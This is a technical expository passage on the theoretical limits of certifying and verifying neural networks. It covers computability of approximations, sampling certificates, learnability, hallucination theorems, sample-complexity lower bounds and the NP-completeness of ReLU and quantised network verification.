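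Ulmann, Bournez and colleagues (2026), in *Analog and hybrid computing in the 21st century*, argue that analogue machines have no such advantage. They start from a model that Claude Shannon introduced in 1941, a network of adders, multipliers and integrators whose output signal must equal f(t) at time t. A more permissive version takes the input as a starting value, and its answer is the value that a signal approaches over time. On a closed and bounded domain, this version computes exactly the same real functions as a Turing machine. Some idealised machines can compute more, but according to Bournez they lose this extra power if the computation must withstand arbitrarily small disturbances. For example, a circuit that computes a step function by comparing a voltage with a threshold cannot give a reliable answer at the threshold if the slightest noise can push the voltage to either side.

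This is strong evidence against the hope that better analogue hardware would remove the barriers, since every physical device has some noise. But it is a theorem about models and doesn't settle what physics allows. Davis (2004), in *reply to Toby Ord re hypercomputation*, quotes Ord, a philosopher, as calling it an open question whether computation beyond Turing machines is physically possible.

In *Why there is no such discipline as hypercomputation*, the logician Martin Davis (2006) imagines engineers unveiling a device that they guarantee will print a sequence no Turing machine can compute. He doubts that anyone could ever verify such a device, because observers see only finitely many of its outputs, and every finite sequence is also the beginning of a computable one. Tests of the outputs alone therefore cannot confirm the guarantee, and a buyer would have to rely on a physical theory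 of how the device works.

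## Proofs about average error

Ordinary computers can overcome some of these barriers when a small average error is enough. No program computes the step function that jumps at 1/2, and no continuous approximator has a worst-case error below 1/2. But the ramp of half-width d has an average error of d/2 under uniform inputs, so a program that needs an average error of one millionth can use the ramp with d = 0.000002.

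Marian Pour-El and Ian Richards built a definition on this idea in their 1989 book *Computability in Analysis and Physics*. They measure the distance between f and g by the *L^p norm*, which is the p-th root of the mean of |f − g|^p, for some p of at least 1. A function on [0, 1] is *L^p-computable* if a single program, given any k, produces a computable continuous function within 2^−k of it in this norm. With p = 1 the distance is the average error, and larger values of p give more weight to large errors. For the ramp and the step, the distance is

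½ · (2d/(p + 1))^(1/p).

For every finite p, the L^p distance between the step function and the ramp shrinks to 0 as the ramp gets narrower, so the step function is L^p-computable. If the ramp's width stays fixed and p grows, the distance approaches 1/2, the worst-case error.

An algorithm can approximate a step function to any desired average error only if the function jumps at a computable number. If the function steps from 0 to 1 at a, its mean over [0, 1] is 1 − a. Given an algorithm that produces approximators with ever smaller average error, we can calculate their means, which converge to 1 − a at a known rate, so a is computable. The number c, whose digits encode the halting problem, is not computable, so the step function that jumps at c is uncomputable even on average.

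An L^p guarantee does not bound the error at any particular input. Changing the target at a single point leaves every average under the uniform distribution unchanged, so an approximator has the same average error whether the step's value at the jump is 0 or 1. Under other distributions, a single point can matter. If one input in ten is exactly 1/2, every ramp centred on 1/2 has an average error of at least 0.05, however narrow it is. A ramp that reaches 1 at exactly 1/2 avoids this, but its designer has to know that inputs cluster there.

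### Programs that always answer

In 1991, Ker-I Ko proposed a similar concept for yes-or-no questions, *recursive approximability*. A set is recursively approximable if some program takes an input x and a number n, always halts, and gives the wrong answer about membership only on inputs whose total measure (length, area or probability) is at most 2^−n. For example, to decide whether x is at least 1/2, the program can read x to within 2^−(n+2) and treat the reading as exact. It can be wrong only when x is within 2^−(n+2) of 1/2, an interval of length 2^−(n+1).

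Crook and colleagues made the opposite choice, with classifiers that never give a wrong label but may run forever. Parker's *Three concepts of decidability for general subsets of uncountable spaces* (2006) compares Ko's concept with two others. A set is *decidable up to measure zero* if one program is right except on a set of measure zero, where it may err or never halt. It is *decidable ignoring boundaries* if a program answers correctly everywhere except on the set's boundary, where it runs forever. Parker showed that an interval of positive length satisfies each of the three concepts exactly when both its endpoints are computable.

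For some more complicated sets, a program can decide membership with an arbitrarily small probability of error, but not with probability 1. One of Parker's examples starts with the interval [0, 1] and repeatedly removes an open piece from the middle of every remaining interval. The pieces removed in round i have a total length of 2^−(i+1), so the set that remains in the end has length 1/2, but it contains no interval. Suppose a program answers "in the set" for some input after reading finitely many approximations. It can give the same answer for all inputs close enough to that one, and these include a whole removed piece, so it errs on a set of positive length. No program can therefore decide membership with probability 1. A program that is allowed some error can stop after round n and test whether x is in what remains. The later rounds remove only 2^−(n+1) more, and the strips around the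 endpoints can be made arbitrarily thin, so the probability of error can be as small as the user wants.

Boche and colleagues mention recursive approximability as a promising concept for guarantees about a whole input domain, such as a bound on the probability of error. They did not pursue it because such a bound does not tell a user whether the answer for a particular input is right, and because, in their view, no "acknowledged algorithmic notion" exists for studying such guarantees. The first reason is correct, but the second is too pessimistic, since Bosserhoff had published a general framework in 2008, in *Notions of Probabilistic Computability on Represented Spaces*. It extends Parker's definition for sets and Ko's definition for functions on the real line to functions on a wide range of spaces. It also adds *computability in the mean*, which requires a program that can bring the average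 error below 2^−n for every n. Few people working on neural networks use these definitions.

Computability in the mean implies approximability, by Markov's inequality. The converse holds if the errors are bounded, as they are for class labels. If a program is within 2^−n of the target except on a set of probability 2^−n, and its error never exceeds 1, its average error is at most 2 · 2^−n. The converse can fail for unbounded targets. Let f(x) = 1/x for x between 0 and 1, and f(0) = 0. A program that must halt at 0 can give the same answer for all sufficiently small x. Its error then has an infinite mean, because 1/x has an infinite mean near 0, but the set of inputs with large errors can still be made as small as the user likes.

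### Targets that stay uncomputable on average

With enough units, a network can get as close as desired to any bounded target on average, under very mild conditions. Finding that network can still be impossible. Parker shows this with a variant of the dust in which the halting problem controls how much each round removes. A program runs all Turing machines side by side and lists those that halt, in the order in which it discovers them. If the i-th machine on this list has the number k, round i removes a total length of 2^−k. The length left at the end is

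1 − (the sum of 2^−k over all machines k that halt),

and its binary digits reveal which machines halt.

For every tolerance, stopping after enough rounds gives a classifier whose probability of error is within that tolerance. But no program can compute how many rounds are enough, because such a program could also be used to compute the remaining length to any precision and so solve the halting problem. Late rounds can matter because a low-numbered machine that halts only after a very long time removes a large piece in a very late round.

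The same thing happens in an inverse problem. Suppose a device multiplies the entries of a signal by known positive factors x₀, x₁, x₂, …, and a program recovers the signal by dividing by them. If the factors get arbitrarily small, division can magnify tiny measurement errors without limit. Joseph Traub and Arthur Werschulz asked whether such problems become computable on average when the measurements are random with a Gaussian (normal) distribution. Let the measurements be independent, with the i-th having mean 0 and variance 2^−i. The mean squared size of the recovered signal is then the sum of 2^−i/xᵢ² over all i.

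If this sum is finite, a program can recover the first N entries and set the rest to 0. Its mean squared error is the sum of the omitted terms, so for any tolerance, some N is large enough. However, for some computable factors the sum is finite but encodes the halting problem, and no program of any kind can meet every tolerance it is given. A program that is also given the value of the sum can do so, by adding up terms until the remainder is small enough.

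### Certifying an average error

The halting example also shows that certifying a small average error can be impossible. Its target is 1 on the interval I_n = [4^−(n+1), 2 · 4^−(n+1)] if machine n halts, and 0 otherwise. For any list of bits b₀, …, b_n, a ReLU network can output b_k on each interval I_k up to I_n and 0 on all the smaller intervals. The network changes value only in the gaps between intervals, using two units per gap, as in the ramp.

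Define the total error as the area between target and network over the domain. If all the stored bits are correct, errors can occur only on the intervals after I_n, whose lengths add up to

4^−(n+2) + 4^−(n+3) + … = 4^−(n+1)/3.

If some stored bit is wrong, the network is off by 1 throughout an interval of length at least 4^−(n+1). Its total error is therefore at least three times the bound for a network with correct bits.

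Suppose a certifier accepts every network with a total error of at most 4^−(n+1)/3, rejects every network with a total error of 4^−(n+1) or more, and may do either in between. To find out whether machine n halts, a program could build the networks for all 2^(n+1) lists of bits and run the certifier on each. The certifier would accept exactly one network, and the last bit in that network's list would be the answer. Since no program solves the halting problem, no such certifier works for every n. The tolerant certifier in the previous section used similar slack, but it could compute the target.

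This example uses an artificial target, and it rules out only a certifier that works at every tolerance. For a fixed tolerance, a few bits are enough. The domain has a total length of 1/3, so under uniform inputs the average error is three times the total error. A network with the correct bits for machines 0 to 9 has an average error of at most 4^−10, which is less than one in a million. If the list starts with the smallest machines, a person can work out those ten bits by hand.

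Randomness alone does not help the certifier. If a program that tosses coins gave the right verdict with probability at least 2/3, a deterministic program could work through its possible sequences of tosses and return the majority verdict. A certifier needs information about the target, which correctly labelled examples can provide.

### Sampling certificates

Suppose a network is fixed and its error on every input is between 0 and 1. Someone draws n inputs independently from the distribution of interest, obtains the correct output for each, and averages the network's errors. *Hoeffding's inequality*, which Wassily Hoeffding published in 1963, states that the probability of this average being off from the true average error by t or more is at most

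2 · e^(−2nt²).

For t = 0.01 and a probability of at most 0.001, n must be at least ln(2,000)/0.0002, or 38,005 after rounding up. This number does not depend on the size of the network or the number of input coordinates, and we can apply the inequality without knowing how the network works. The 99.9% confidence refers to the sampling procedure, meaning that the estimate is off by 0.01 or more in at most one out of a thousand such tests.

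Since n grows with 1/t², estimating an average to within one in a million at the same confidence would take about 3.8 trillion samples. A much smaller sample is enough if each answer is simply right or wrong and the test produces no failures. A network with a failure rate of p or more passes all n independent trials with probability at most (1 − p)^n. For p = 0.000001, this falls below 5% when n is about 3 million.

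| Claim about a fixed network | Confidence | Labelled samples |
|---|---|---|
| Average error known to within 0.01 | 99.9% | 38,005 |
| Average error known to within 0.001 | 99.9% | about 3.8 million |
| Failure rate below 1 in 1,000, after no failures | 95% | 2,995 |
| Failure rate below 1 in 1,000,000, after no failures | 95% | about 3 million |

The tester has to choose the number of trials in advance. Someone who starts again after every failure and reports only the first clean run will eventually certify almost any network. (The section on experiments covers ways to estimate rare failures with fewer trials.)

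The correct outputs must come from an outside source, such as experts, measurements or a slow but reliable simulation. In the halting example, somebody has to know whether the machines in the sample halt. This is feasible because, with 38,005 uniform inputs, there is only about a 1% chance that any of them falls in the interval of a machine numbered 11 or higher. Wrong labels can shift the measured failure rate by as much as the share of labels that are wrong. A few expert mistakes hardly matter when the average error is a few percent, but a claim of one failure in a million needs labels that are wrong less than once in a million.

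The inputs during use must also follow the same distribution as the test inputs. If the distribution changes so that the probability of every set of inputs shifts by at most v, the average error rises by at most v. When v is 0.001, an average error of 0.01 can rise to at most 0.011, but the bound is useless for a failure rate of one in a million, which could grow a thousandfold.

### Learning with a computable algorithm

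Using the samples to choose a network weakens the test, because a bad network can do well on them by luck. With M candidates, the probability that at least one estimate is off by t or more is at most M times the bound for a single network. For a million candidates fixed in advance, the number of samples needed rises only from 38,005 to about 107,000, because it grows with the logarithm of M.

The same kind of counting works for programs. There are about 2^1000 programs of up to 1,000 bits, and any one that mislabels more than 5% of inputs has at most a 0.95^n chance of fitting n random examples. If the target is among these programs, about 13,700 examples are enough to give 99.9% confidence that every one of them that fits all the examples has an error of at most 5%. A learner that returns the shortest program that fits the examples therefore needs a number of examples roughly proportional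 to the length of the target program.

No computer can run this learner in general, because some programs never halt and the learner cannot determine which ones. Ryabko's *On computability of pattern recognition problems* studies learners that must be computable. The targets are programs that label all strings of 0s and 1s of some fixed length. For every computable learner and every computable function β, however fast it grows (for instance, β(l) = 2^(2^l)), there is a target program of some length l for which the learner's error under uniform inputs is still above 5% after more than β(l) examples. This holds however the examples are chosen, even if the learner picks them.

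Ryabko proves this through data compression. A long string of bits can serve as a table of labels, with one bit for each input. If a learner could predict the table from a few entries with under 5% errors, those entries and a list of the errors would describe the string in fewer bits than it contains. A learner with a computable bound on the number of examples it needs would therefore yield a computable compressor that shortens every long string produced by a sufficiently short program. No such compressor exists, because every computable compressor fails to shorten some long string that a short program can produce. One example is string number 2^(2^100) among those the compressor fails to shorten, which a short program can find by running the compressor on each string in order and counting the failures.

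For each program length, some finite number of examples is still enough. A short program can only work on strings up to some maximum length, so a learner that memorises examples will eventually see almost all the likely inputs. But that maximum grows faster than any computable function of the program's length.

The barrier comes from programs with no known limit on their running time. With a known limit, a learner can run every candidate up to the limit and discard those that have not finished, and the number of examples needed is again proportional to program length. Networks of a fixed size have such a limit. A network with 10,000 weights of 32 bits each takes 320,000 bits to describe, so by the same counting, about 4.3 million examples are enough for an error of 5% if some network of that size labels every input correctly. The learner still has to find a network that fits all the examples,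 and trying all 2^320,000 possible networks is infeasible.

### A learner that decides when to stop

In Ryabko's setting, someone fixes the number of examples before learning starts. Soloveichik (2008), in *Statistical Learning of Arbitrary Computable Classifiers*, let the learner request examples until it had enough. Some computable learner then succeeds for every computable target and every distribution of inputs. It works as follows:

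1. List all programs as h₁, h₂, h₃ and so on, and run them side by side, since any of them may fail to halt.
2. Test program hᵢ on the first m(i) examples, where m(i) is (2 · ln i + ln(1/δ) + ln(π²/6))/ε, rounded up.
3. Return the first program that passes its test.

The learner always stops, because the target is on the list and will pass. With probability at least 1 − δ, the returned program has an error below ε. For ε = 0.05 and δ = 0.001, the first program on the list needs 149 correct answers to pass, and the millionth needs 701. The tests get longer down the list because each extra candidate adds to the chance that a bad program passes by luck. The returned program may run forever on some inputs, and those inputs count towards its error.

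An average-case guarantee is therefore possible for any computable target, and it comes with the learned program. But the number of examples needed can't be bounded in advance. Soloveichik proved that for every computable learner there is a single target such that, for any given number of examples, some distribution can make the learner need more. At the values above, the probability of this is at least 89%.

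In the algorithm, one reason is that a correct program early in the list may be very slow. The learner cannot determine whether it will ever finish, so it moves on to later programs and requests more examples for their longer tests. The proof for all learners uses a target program that simulates the learner and outputs the least helpful labels possible. If the learner could consult an oracle for the halting problem, it could test the programs one at a time, and a bound that depends only on the target would exist. The extra examples make up for missing information about halting and are not needed for statistical reasons.

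### Deciding whether a class is learnable

Most learning theory avoids these difficulties by restricting the target to a class of functions. A class is *PAC learnable* (probably approximately correct) if, for any desired accuracy and confidence, some fixed number of examples is enough to learn every target in the class under every distribution. With two labels, a class is PAC learnable exactly when its *VC dimension* is finite. The VC dimension is the size of the largest set of inputs that functions in the class can label in every possible way.

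*From Undecidability of Non-Triviality and Finiteness to Undecidability of Learnability* proves that no algorithm can decide whether an arbitrary class is learnable. The proof makes learnability depend on whether a Turing machine M halts. In a simplified version, the class contains every function from the natural numbers to {0, 1} that equals 1 at only finitely many inputs, and equals 1 at n only if M is still running after n steps. If M halts, only finitely many inputs can have the value 1, so the class is finite and therefore learnable. If M runs forever, every finite set of inputs can receive every possible labelling, so the VC dimension is infinite and the class is not learnable. A program can list the functions in the class in either case, but deciding whether the class is learnable would solve the halting problem.

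The paper also constructs a class that is learnable if a given system of axioms is consistent, although its learnability cannot be proved from those axioms. Neither result affects the usual networks. A ReLU network with a fixed architecture has a finite VC dimension with known explicit bounds. The theorem rules out a universal test for whether new kinds of models are learnable, but a proof for a particular kind may be easy.

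*On Computable Learning of Continuous Features* (Ackerman, Asilis and colleagues, 2021) constructs a class that is PAC learnable, but not by any computable learner that both always returns a member of the class and needs a number of examples that a program can calculate. The paper also gives conditions under which a learner that minimises the error on its examples is computable. Its framework covers inputs of real numbers, whereas Ryabko and Soloveichik used strings.

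### Are hallucinations inevitable?

A language model *hallucinates* when it produces false statements. Two papers on hallucination seem to contradict each other because one is about whether errors exist and the other is about how likely they are.

Xu, Jain and Kankanhalli (2024), in *Hallucination is Inevitable*, treat a language model as a computable function from input texts to output texts, and the truth as another such function. The model hallucinates on an input if its output differs from the true one. By this definition, "I don't know" is a hallucination unless it is the correct output. Suppose a program can list a collection of models h₀, h₁, h₂, …, such as all those that run within a certain time limit. If s₀, s₁, s₂, … are all the input texts, we can define a truth function whose value at each sᵢ differs from the outputs of h₀, …, hᵢ on sᵢ. This function is computable, because finding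 its value at sᵢ requires running only i + 1 models. Every model on the list is wrong on infinitely many inputs, since h_j is wrong on s_j and every later text.

The truth function depends on the models, so the theorem does not show that a given model must err about a particular subject, such as geography or chemistry. It also does not show how often a model errs. Suppose the text sᵢ comes up with probability 2^−(i+1). A model that errs only on s₃₀ and all later texts errs on infinitely many texts, but their total probability is 2^−30, about one in a billion.

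Replying in *Hallucinations are inevitable but can be made statistically negligible*, Suzuki and colleagues (2025) accept the theorem but prove that enough training data of sufficient quality can make the probability of a hallucination as small as desired. A simple argument shows how both results can hold. Under any fixed distribution over finite texts, some finite set of inputs has total probability at least 99.9%. A model that stores the correct outputs for this set hallucinates with probability at most 0.1%, even if it is wrong on every other input.

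In ordinary use, the probability matters more, as Suzuki and colleagues argue, but it doesn't protect against an attacker. Like every average-case guarantee, the result also requires correct data and a stable distribution of inputs.

The amount of data can also be an obstacle. With a vocabulary of only 1,000 words, there are 10^30 possible ten-word prompts, so storing answers works only if people mostly ask the same questions. To answer new questions, a model must rely on regularities in the truth function, and the functions that Xu and colleagues construct need not have any that the model can use.

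## Lower bounds on samples and computing time

Many methods, such as storing every answer, would give an error guarantee if samples and computing time were unlimited. A guarantee requires the target's value at enough inputs, and enough computing time to turn those values, or a description of the network, into a proof. A problem can require few samples but an infeasible amount of computing time, or the reverse.

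### Checking a network on a grid

Suppose that a target and a network both have a Lipschitz constant of 10 in the maximum norm, which means that moving every input coordinate by at most r changes the output by at most 10r. We can divide the interval [0, 1] into 200 pieces of length 0.005 and compare the two functions at the midpoint of each piece. Every input is within 0.0025 of a midpoint. The difference between the functions has a Lipschitz constant of at most 20, so it changes by at most 0.05 over that distance. If the functions agree to within 0.05 at all 200 midpoints, the worst-case error is therefore at most 0.10.

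The argument works for any number of inputs d, but the grid has 200^d points. Ten inputs give about 10^23 points, which would take about three million years to check at a billion comparisons per second.

Choosing the points more cleverly does not solve the problem. Suppose the network outputs 0 everywhere, and the target is also 0 at every point the tester tries. With ten inputs and fewer than 50^10 points (about 10^17), cubes of side 0.02 centred on those points cannot fill the unit cube, because their total volume is below 1, so some input y is more than 0.01 away from all of them. The target could have a pyramid of height 0.1 and slope 10 centred on y, and all the tested points would miss it. So no test with fewer than 50^10 points can rule out a worst-case error of 0.1 for every target with this Lipschitz constant.

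The average error in this example is below 10^−19 under uniform inputs, and the number of samples needed to estimate an average using Hoeffding's inequality does not depend on d.

### Learning a network to uniform accuracy

These calculations allow any target with a limited slope. Berner, Grohs and Voigtlaender (2022), in *Learning ReLU networks to high uniform accuracy is intractable*, proved that even a target that is itself a small network, and so is completely described by a short list of weights, can require an enormous number of samples.

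Their learner knows that the target is a ReLU network with d inputs, L layers (at least three), up to 3d units per layer, and weights and biases no larger than c. It chooses m inputs and receives the exact outputs. To come within 1/1024 of every such network at every input, it needs

m ≥ 2^d · c^(dL) · (3d)^(d(L−2)).

With three layers and c = 1, the bound is (6d)^d. With ten inputs, the network has at most 1,291 weights and biases, yet the learner needs at least 6 × 10^17 samples. With 15 inputs, seven layers and weights up to 2, the bound is about 10^160.

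| Inputs | Grid above (sufficient) | Any test for an error of 0.1 (necessary) | Learning a three-layer network with c = 1 to within 1/1024 (necessary) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 200 | 50 | 6 |
| 2 | 40,000 | 2,500 | 144 |
| 3 | 8 million | 125,000 | 5,832 |
| 10 | 10^23 | 10^17 | 6 × 10^17 |

The proof again hides a bump between the samples. The hard part is building the bump from a network with limited weights. Three ReLU units make a tooth in one coordinate, so 3d units can make one in each. If the teeth t₁, …, t_d have height 1, a unit in the next layer can output

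ReLU(t₁ + … + t_d − (d − 1)),

which is zero unless all the teeth are positive. Each further layer can amplify the bump, because 3d units can carry copies of the same signal and the next layer can add them up. An extra layer therefore multiplies the number of samples in the bound by (3dc)^d.

If the possible places for a bump do not overlap and there are twice as many places as samples, at least half of the places contain no sample. A learner therefore misses at least half of the possible bumps, even if it picks its inputs at random or picks each one after seeing the earlier outputs.

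Berner and colleagues also give an upper bound, using an algorithm that answers every query with the output of a nearby sample. For the ten-input example, this algorithm guarantees success with about 4 × 10^69 samples, so the number needed could be anywhere between the lower bound of 6 × 10^17 and that figure. They suspect that neither bound is the best possible. In both bounds, the worst-case error shrinks in proportion to m^(−1/d), so halving the error with ten inputs takes about 1,024 times as many samples. Knowing that the target is a small network does not improve that exponent.

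For the mean squared error, the number of samples needs to grow only polynomially with d. The lower bound also applies only to classes that contain such bumps. As Berner and colleagues note, m samples exactly determine a one-variable polynomial of degree below m, and a learner with more information about its target may need fewer samples than the bound requires.

They then trained networks to see whether the gap appears in practice. In 8,640 runs, "student" networks learned from between 100 and 100,000 samples of random "teacher" networks with one or three inputs. The largest error was clearly above the average error throughout. With one input, the largest error also seemed to stop improving as the number of samples increased. In one case with 100 samples, the largest error was 0.0027 and the mean error 0.00024, because the teacher had spikes that no sample had hit. In a separate example,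 learning a wavy function of one variable from 1,000 samples gave a mean error of 0.0028 and a largest error of 0.19.

The runs used at most three inputs, so they do not test the exponential growth. They also estimated the largest error from random test points, which can miss narrow spikes, so the real gaps may be wider.

### Approximation rates and sample rates

Approximation theorems often state that networks with n parameters can get within about n^(−α) of every function in some class. With α = 10, doubling the parameters reduces the error about a thousandfold. Grohs and Voigtlaender proved in 2021 that, in general, no algorithm based on point samples can reduce the error this fast as the number of samples grows. They called the difference between the two rates the *theory-to-practice gap*. The ten-input networks above are an extreme case, since 1,291 parameters bring the error to zero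 while the error guaranteed by m samples falls only like m^(−1/10).

Their theorem describes how the error behaves as the number of samples goes to infinity, but it gives no usable figure for a particular accuracy. Berner and colleagues later added such a figure. *Theory-to-Practice Gap for Neural Networks and Neural Operators* (2025) extends the gap to *neural operators*, networks whose input is a whole function, such as the temperature at every point of a metal plate.

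### Guarantees for a single input

A user may want a guarantee for one particular input rather than an average over many. *Conformal prediction* methods attach a range to each answer so that the range contains the truth in, say, 95% of cases. They assume only that past and future cases come from the same distribution. Jing Lei and Larry Wasserman proved in 2014 that, without further assumptions, no method can guarantee ranges with a 95% chance of containing the truth at every single input unless those ranges are infinitely long on average.

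The same argument applies to a network's error. Suppose the error is always between 0 and 1, and no single input has positive probability. A procedure measures the error at n random inputs and then reports an upper bound on the error at any new input x. The bound must be correct with probability at least 95% at every x, whatever the target and the distribution.

Suppose a network's error is 0 everywhere, and a region around x is so small that all n samples miss it with probability 99.9%. Changing the target inside the region can make the error there 1, and the procedure must then report 1 at x at least 95% of the time. The change affects the data only 0.1% of the time, so the procedure must also report 1 at least 94.9% of the time for the original target. That report gives no information, because no error exceeds 1.

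In 2021, Rina Barber, Emmanuel Candès, Aaditya Ramdas and Ryan Tibshirani studied a compromise that requires 95% coverage within every group that makes up at least 1% of inputs. A crude way to achieve this is to require 99.95% coverage overall, since failures on 0.05% of all inputs can affect at most 5% of such a group. They proved that no method can do substantially better for all distributions and all such groups.

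The impossibility does not apply to inputs that recur, such as a question that many people ask in the same words, or to a short list of groups fixed in advance. A known limit on the slope also removes it, but only if there are samples close to x. With many input variables, this again requires the grid of samples.

### Why verification is NP-complete

Certification can take a lot of computing time even when it needs no samples. If the target is a constant, for example, the network's weights fully determine the error. To certify a worst-case bound, a program must still check whether the network's output crosses a threshold anywhere in a box of inputs.

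*Verification of Neural Networks (Lecture Notes)* (2026) explains that without ReLU units the network is affine, and linear programming solves the problem in *polynomial time*, meaning that the running time is at most a fixed power of the problem's length. Each ReLU unit can be on or off. If the state of every unit is fixed, the network is affine again, the states become linear inequalities on the input, and one linear program is enough. But n units have 2^n combinations of states, so checking every combination for 300 units takes about 10^90 linear programs.

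The problem is in the class *NP* because a correct guess would make it easy. *NP* contains the yes-or-no problems where every "yes" has a proof that a computer can check in polynomial time. In *The Complexity of Verifying Feedforward Neural Networks in Quantised Settings* by Alsmann, Lange and Sälzer (2026), the proof is the list of on and off states, which a linear program checks. A violating input would also work as a proof if it doesn't have too many digits. Sälzer and Lange (2021), in *Reachability Is NP-Complete Even for the Simplest Neural Networks*, pointed out that guessing real numbers isn't a valid method unless their length is limited. The expanded version, *Reachability In Simple Neural Networks* (2022), proves a bound that an earlier argument had left out.

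Verification is also *NP-complete*, which means that a polynomial-time algorithm for it would give one for every problem in NP. Soltanalian (2026), in *Random Parameter Noise Does Not Make Exact ReLU Verification Easy*, has a compact construction that shows why. It starts from 3-SAT, the problem of finding true-or-false values that satisfy a list of clauses such as "A or B or not C". Each variable becomes an input x between 0 and 1, and "not x" has the value 1 − x. Every clause gets four ReLU units:

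- Three units output ReLU(v − 1/2), where v is the value of one of the three terms. Each has an output weight of 2/3.
- The fourth outputs ReLU(a − 1/3), where a is the average of the three values. Its output weight is −1.

If k terms are true, with k at least 1, the first three units contribute k/3 and the fourth subtracts (k − 1)/3, which leaves 1/3. If no term is true, the clause contributes 0. With m clauses, the output is m/3 when all of them are satisfied and at most (m − 1)/3 otherwise. Allowing inputs between 0 and 1 does not raise the maximum output, because rounding them to 0 or 1 never lowers the output. A verifier that determines whether the output can reach m/3 therefore solves 3-SAT.

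Nobody has proved that NP-complete problems lack polynomial-time algorithms. Aaronson (2026), in *The stochastic parrots have apparently proved the Riemann Hypothesis*, calls this question, known as P versus NP, the "Final Boss" of mathematics now that AI has apparently proved the Riemann hypothesis. Most computer scientists expect that no such algorithms exist, and the hardness of verification depends on this being true.

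A single bad input is a short proof that a network violates its bound, but a network that meets the bound may have no short proof that it does. If every such network had a proof that a computer could check in polynomial time, NP would equal coNP, which most experts also doubt. The proof could then be too long to write down, even for someone who already knew that the network meets its bound.

### Easier cases and particular networks

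Tolerant certification can still be NP-hard, even though its slack makes it computable. Johan Håstad proved that it is NP-hard to distinguish 3-SAT formulas that are fully satisfiable from those in which at most 90% of the clauses can be satisfied. If we rescale the output of the network above, its maximum is 1 in the first case and at most 0.9 in the second. A certifier that may give either verdict when the maximum is between 0.9 and 1 must still distinguish the two cases.

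Soltanalian used this gap to test whether the hard networks depend on perfectly aligned weights and would become easy after small changes. He added random noise with a standard deviation of about 0.0005 to every weight and bias. For a formula with m clauses, the noise changes the right verdict with a probability of at most e^(−m/8). Therefore, unless randomised algorithms can solve all NP problems efficiently, no verifier that is always right can have a polynomial average running time over the noise for every starting network.

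Narrow networks are no easier once they have more than a few units per layer. A ReLU network of width 1 can only rise or only fall, and verifying it takes polynomial time, but *Fractal Gadgets for Neural Networks* (2026) proves that width 4 is enough for NP-completeness, even with a single input. Depth is the reason. The function

T(x) = 2 · ReLU(x) − 4 · ReLU(x − 1/2)

climbs from 0 to 1 and back to 0 on the unit interval. Applying it 30 times takes only 60 units and produces about a billion straight pieces.

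In a shallow network with few inputs, most combinations of on and off units never occur. For a network with three inputs and one hidden layer of 32 units, Soltanalian found the maximum over a box by checking at most 8,436 points. The maximum must lie where three planes meet, and there are only 38 planes, one for each unit and one for each face of the box.

A network that controls a machine runs repeatedly, and each output affects the next input. Bournez, Cohen and Wurm (2026), in *Iterated Narrow Networks*, asked whether a ReLU network of width 4 can reach a forbidden region when each output becomes the next input. The problem is NP-complete if the step limit is no larger than the length of the problem's description. If the limit is written in binary, the number of steps can be exponential in the description's length, and the problem is complete for NEXP, the exponential-time counterpart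 of NP. Without a limit, the problem is undecidable, because such a network can simulate any Turing machine.

Verification can be hard even without ReLU units if the weights are uncertain. *Security Properties of Neural Networks as Decision Problems* (2026) considers affine networks whose weights may lie anywhere in small intervals. Because uncertain weights in successive layers are multiplied together, verification becomes as hard as deciding whether a system of polynomial equations and inequalities has a real solution.

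None of these theorems shows that a particular trained network is hard to verify, as Soltanalian acknowledges of his own. NP-completeness describes how the running time grows across all networks, including those built to encode logic puzzles. For one network and one small region, the difficulty depends on how many units can switch state there. If a network has 1,000 ReLU units but simple bounds show that 980 of them keep the same state throughout the region, 2^20 linear programs, or about a million, are enough. Experiments are needed to determine how often this happens in trained networks and how long real verifiers take. The sample bounds have the same limitation. Berner and colleagues proved that every learner does badly on some target, but left open whether such targets are common.

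### Quantised networks

If the inputs take finitely many values, a program can in principle check them all, so verification is decidable whatever the units are. The 28 × 28 greyscale images in an earlier example would require about 10^1888 checks. If each of the roughly 10^80 atoms in the observable universe had checked 10^20 images per second since the Big Bang, they would have covered about 10^118. Restricting the check to images that differ from a given one by at most one grey level per pixel can still leave 3^784, or about 10^374.

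Verification therefore needs a better method than listing, and there is no reason to expect a fast one, because Alsmann and colleagues proved that the problem remains NP-complete for quantised networks of fixed precision. The problem is in NP because a violating input is now a short string of bits, which a computer can check by running the network.

Henzinger, Lechner and Žikelić (2020), in *Scalable Verification of Quantized Neural Networks (Technical Report)*, had proved an apparently worse result, that verifying quantised networks is PSPACE-hard. This means it is at least as hard as every problem that a computer can solve with a polynomial amount of memory, a class that most researchers believe is larger than NP. They stated the conditions on the networks' outputs in *bit-vector logic*, which can refer to individual bits, and concluded that the extra hardness comes from the networks.

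Alsmann and colleagues instead attribute the difference to the richer language. That can't be the whole explanation, because they also prove that the problem stays NP-complete with this language when the precision is fixed. Henzinger and colleagues' proof uses numbers with 2^k bits in a format whose description only has to state the width, so a fairly short description can stand for numbers too long to store. An 8-bit network on a chip has fixed precision, so NP-completeness is the relevant result for it.

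### Sigmoid units, tanh units and transformers

The case split works because a ReLU network is made of flat pieces. Sigmoid and tanh units are curved, and their formulas contain the exponential function. Nobody knows whether any algorithm can always answer exact questions about networks with such units.

Alfred Tarski's method for deciding statements about real numbers does not cover the exponential function, and in the middle of the twentieth century he asked whether a similar method could. *DNN Verification, Reachability, and the Exponential Function Problem* (Isac, Zohar and colleagues, 2023) considers networks that may combine ReLU, sigmoid and tanh units with a logarithmic unit. It proves that an algorithm for verifying all such networks exists if and only if the answer to Tarski's question is yes.

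Angus Macintyre and Alex Wilkie showed in the 1990s that the theory of the real numbers with the exponential function is decidable if Schanuel's conjecture is true, and *Verisig* (2018) applied this result to sigmoid networks. Schanuel's conjecture was still unproved in late 2026. *Tameness and Complexity in Quantum Field Theory and Gravity* (September 2026) lists the decidability of this theory as a conjecture, and Bournez and colleagues wrote in November that exact verification for smooth units depends on contested hypotheses.

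A tolerance removes this obstacle, as it did for the tolerant certifier. Bournez and colleagues let the verifier give either verdict when the closest output is between δ and 2δ from the forbidden region. They proved that this version is NP-complete for sigmoid, tanh and most other common units, even at width 6, so it is about as hard as exact ReLU verification.

Transformers, the networks behind language models, add a difficulty because their inputs vary in length. In *Transformer Encoder Satisfiability* (2025), Marco Sälzer, Eric Alsmann and Martin Lange studied the problem of deciding whether a transformer encoder accepts at least one input, of any length. This problem is undecidable for the idealised models common in theoretical work. With fixed-width arithmetic it becomes decidable, but some versions are still NEXP-hard. Real models also have a maximum input length, so the number of possible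 inputs is finite but still far too large to list them all.

### Exact average error

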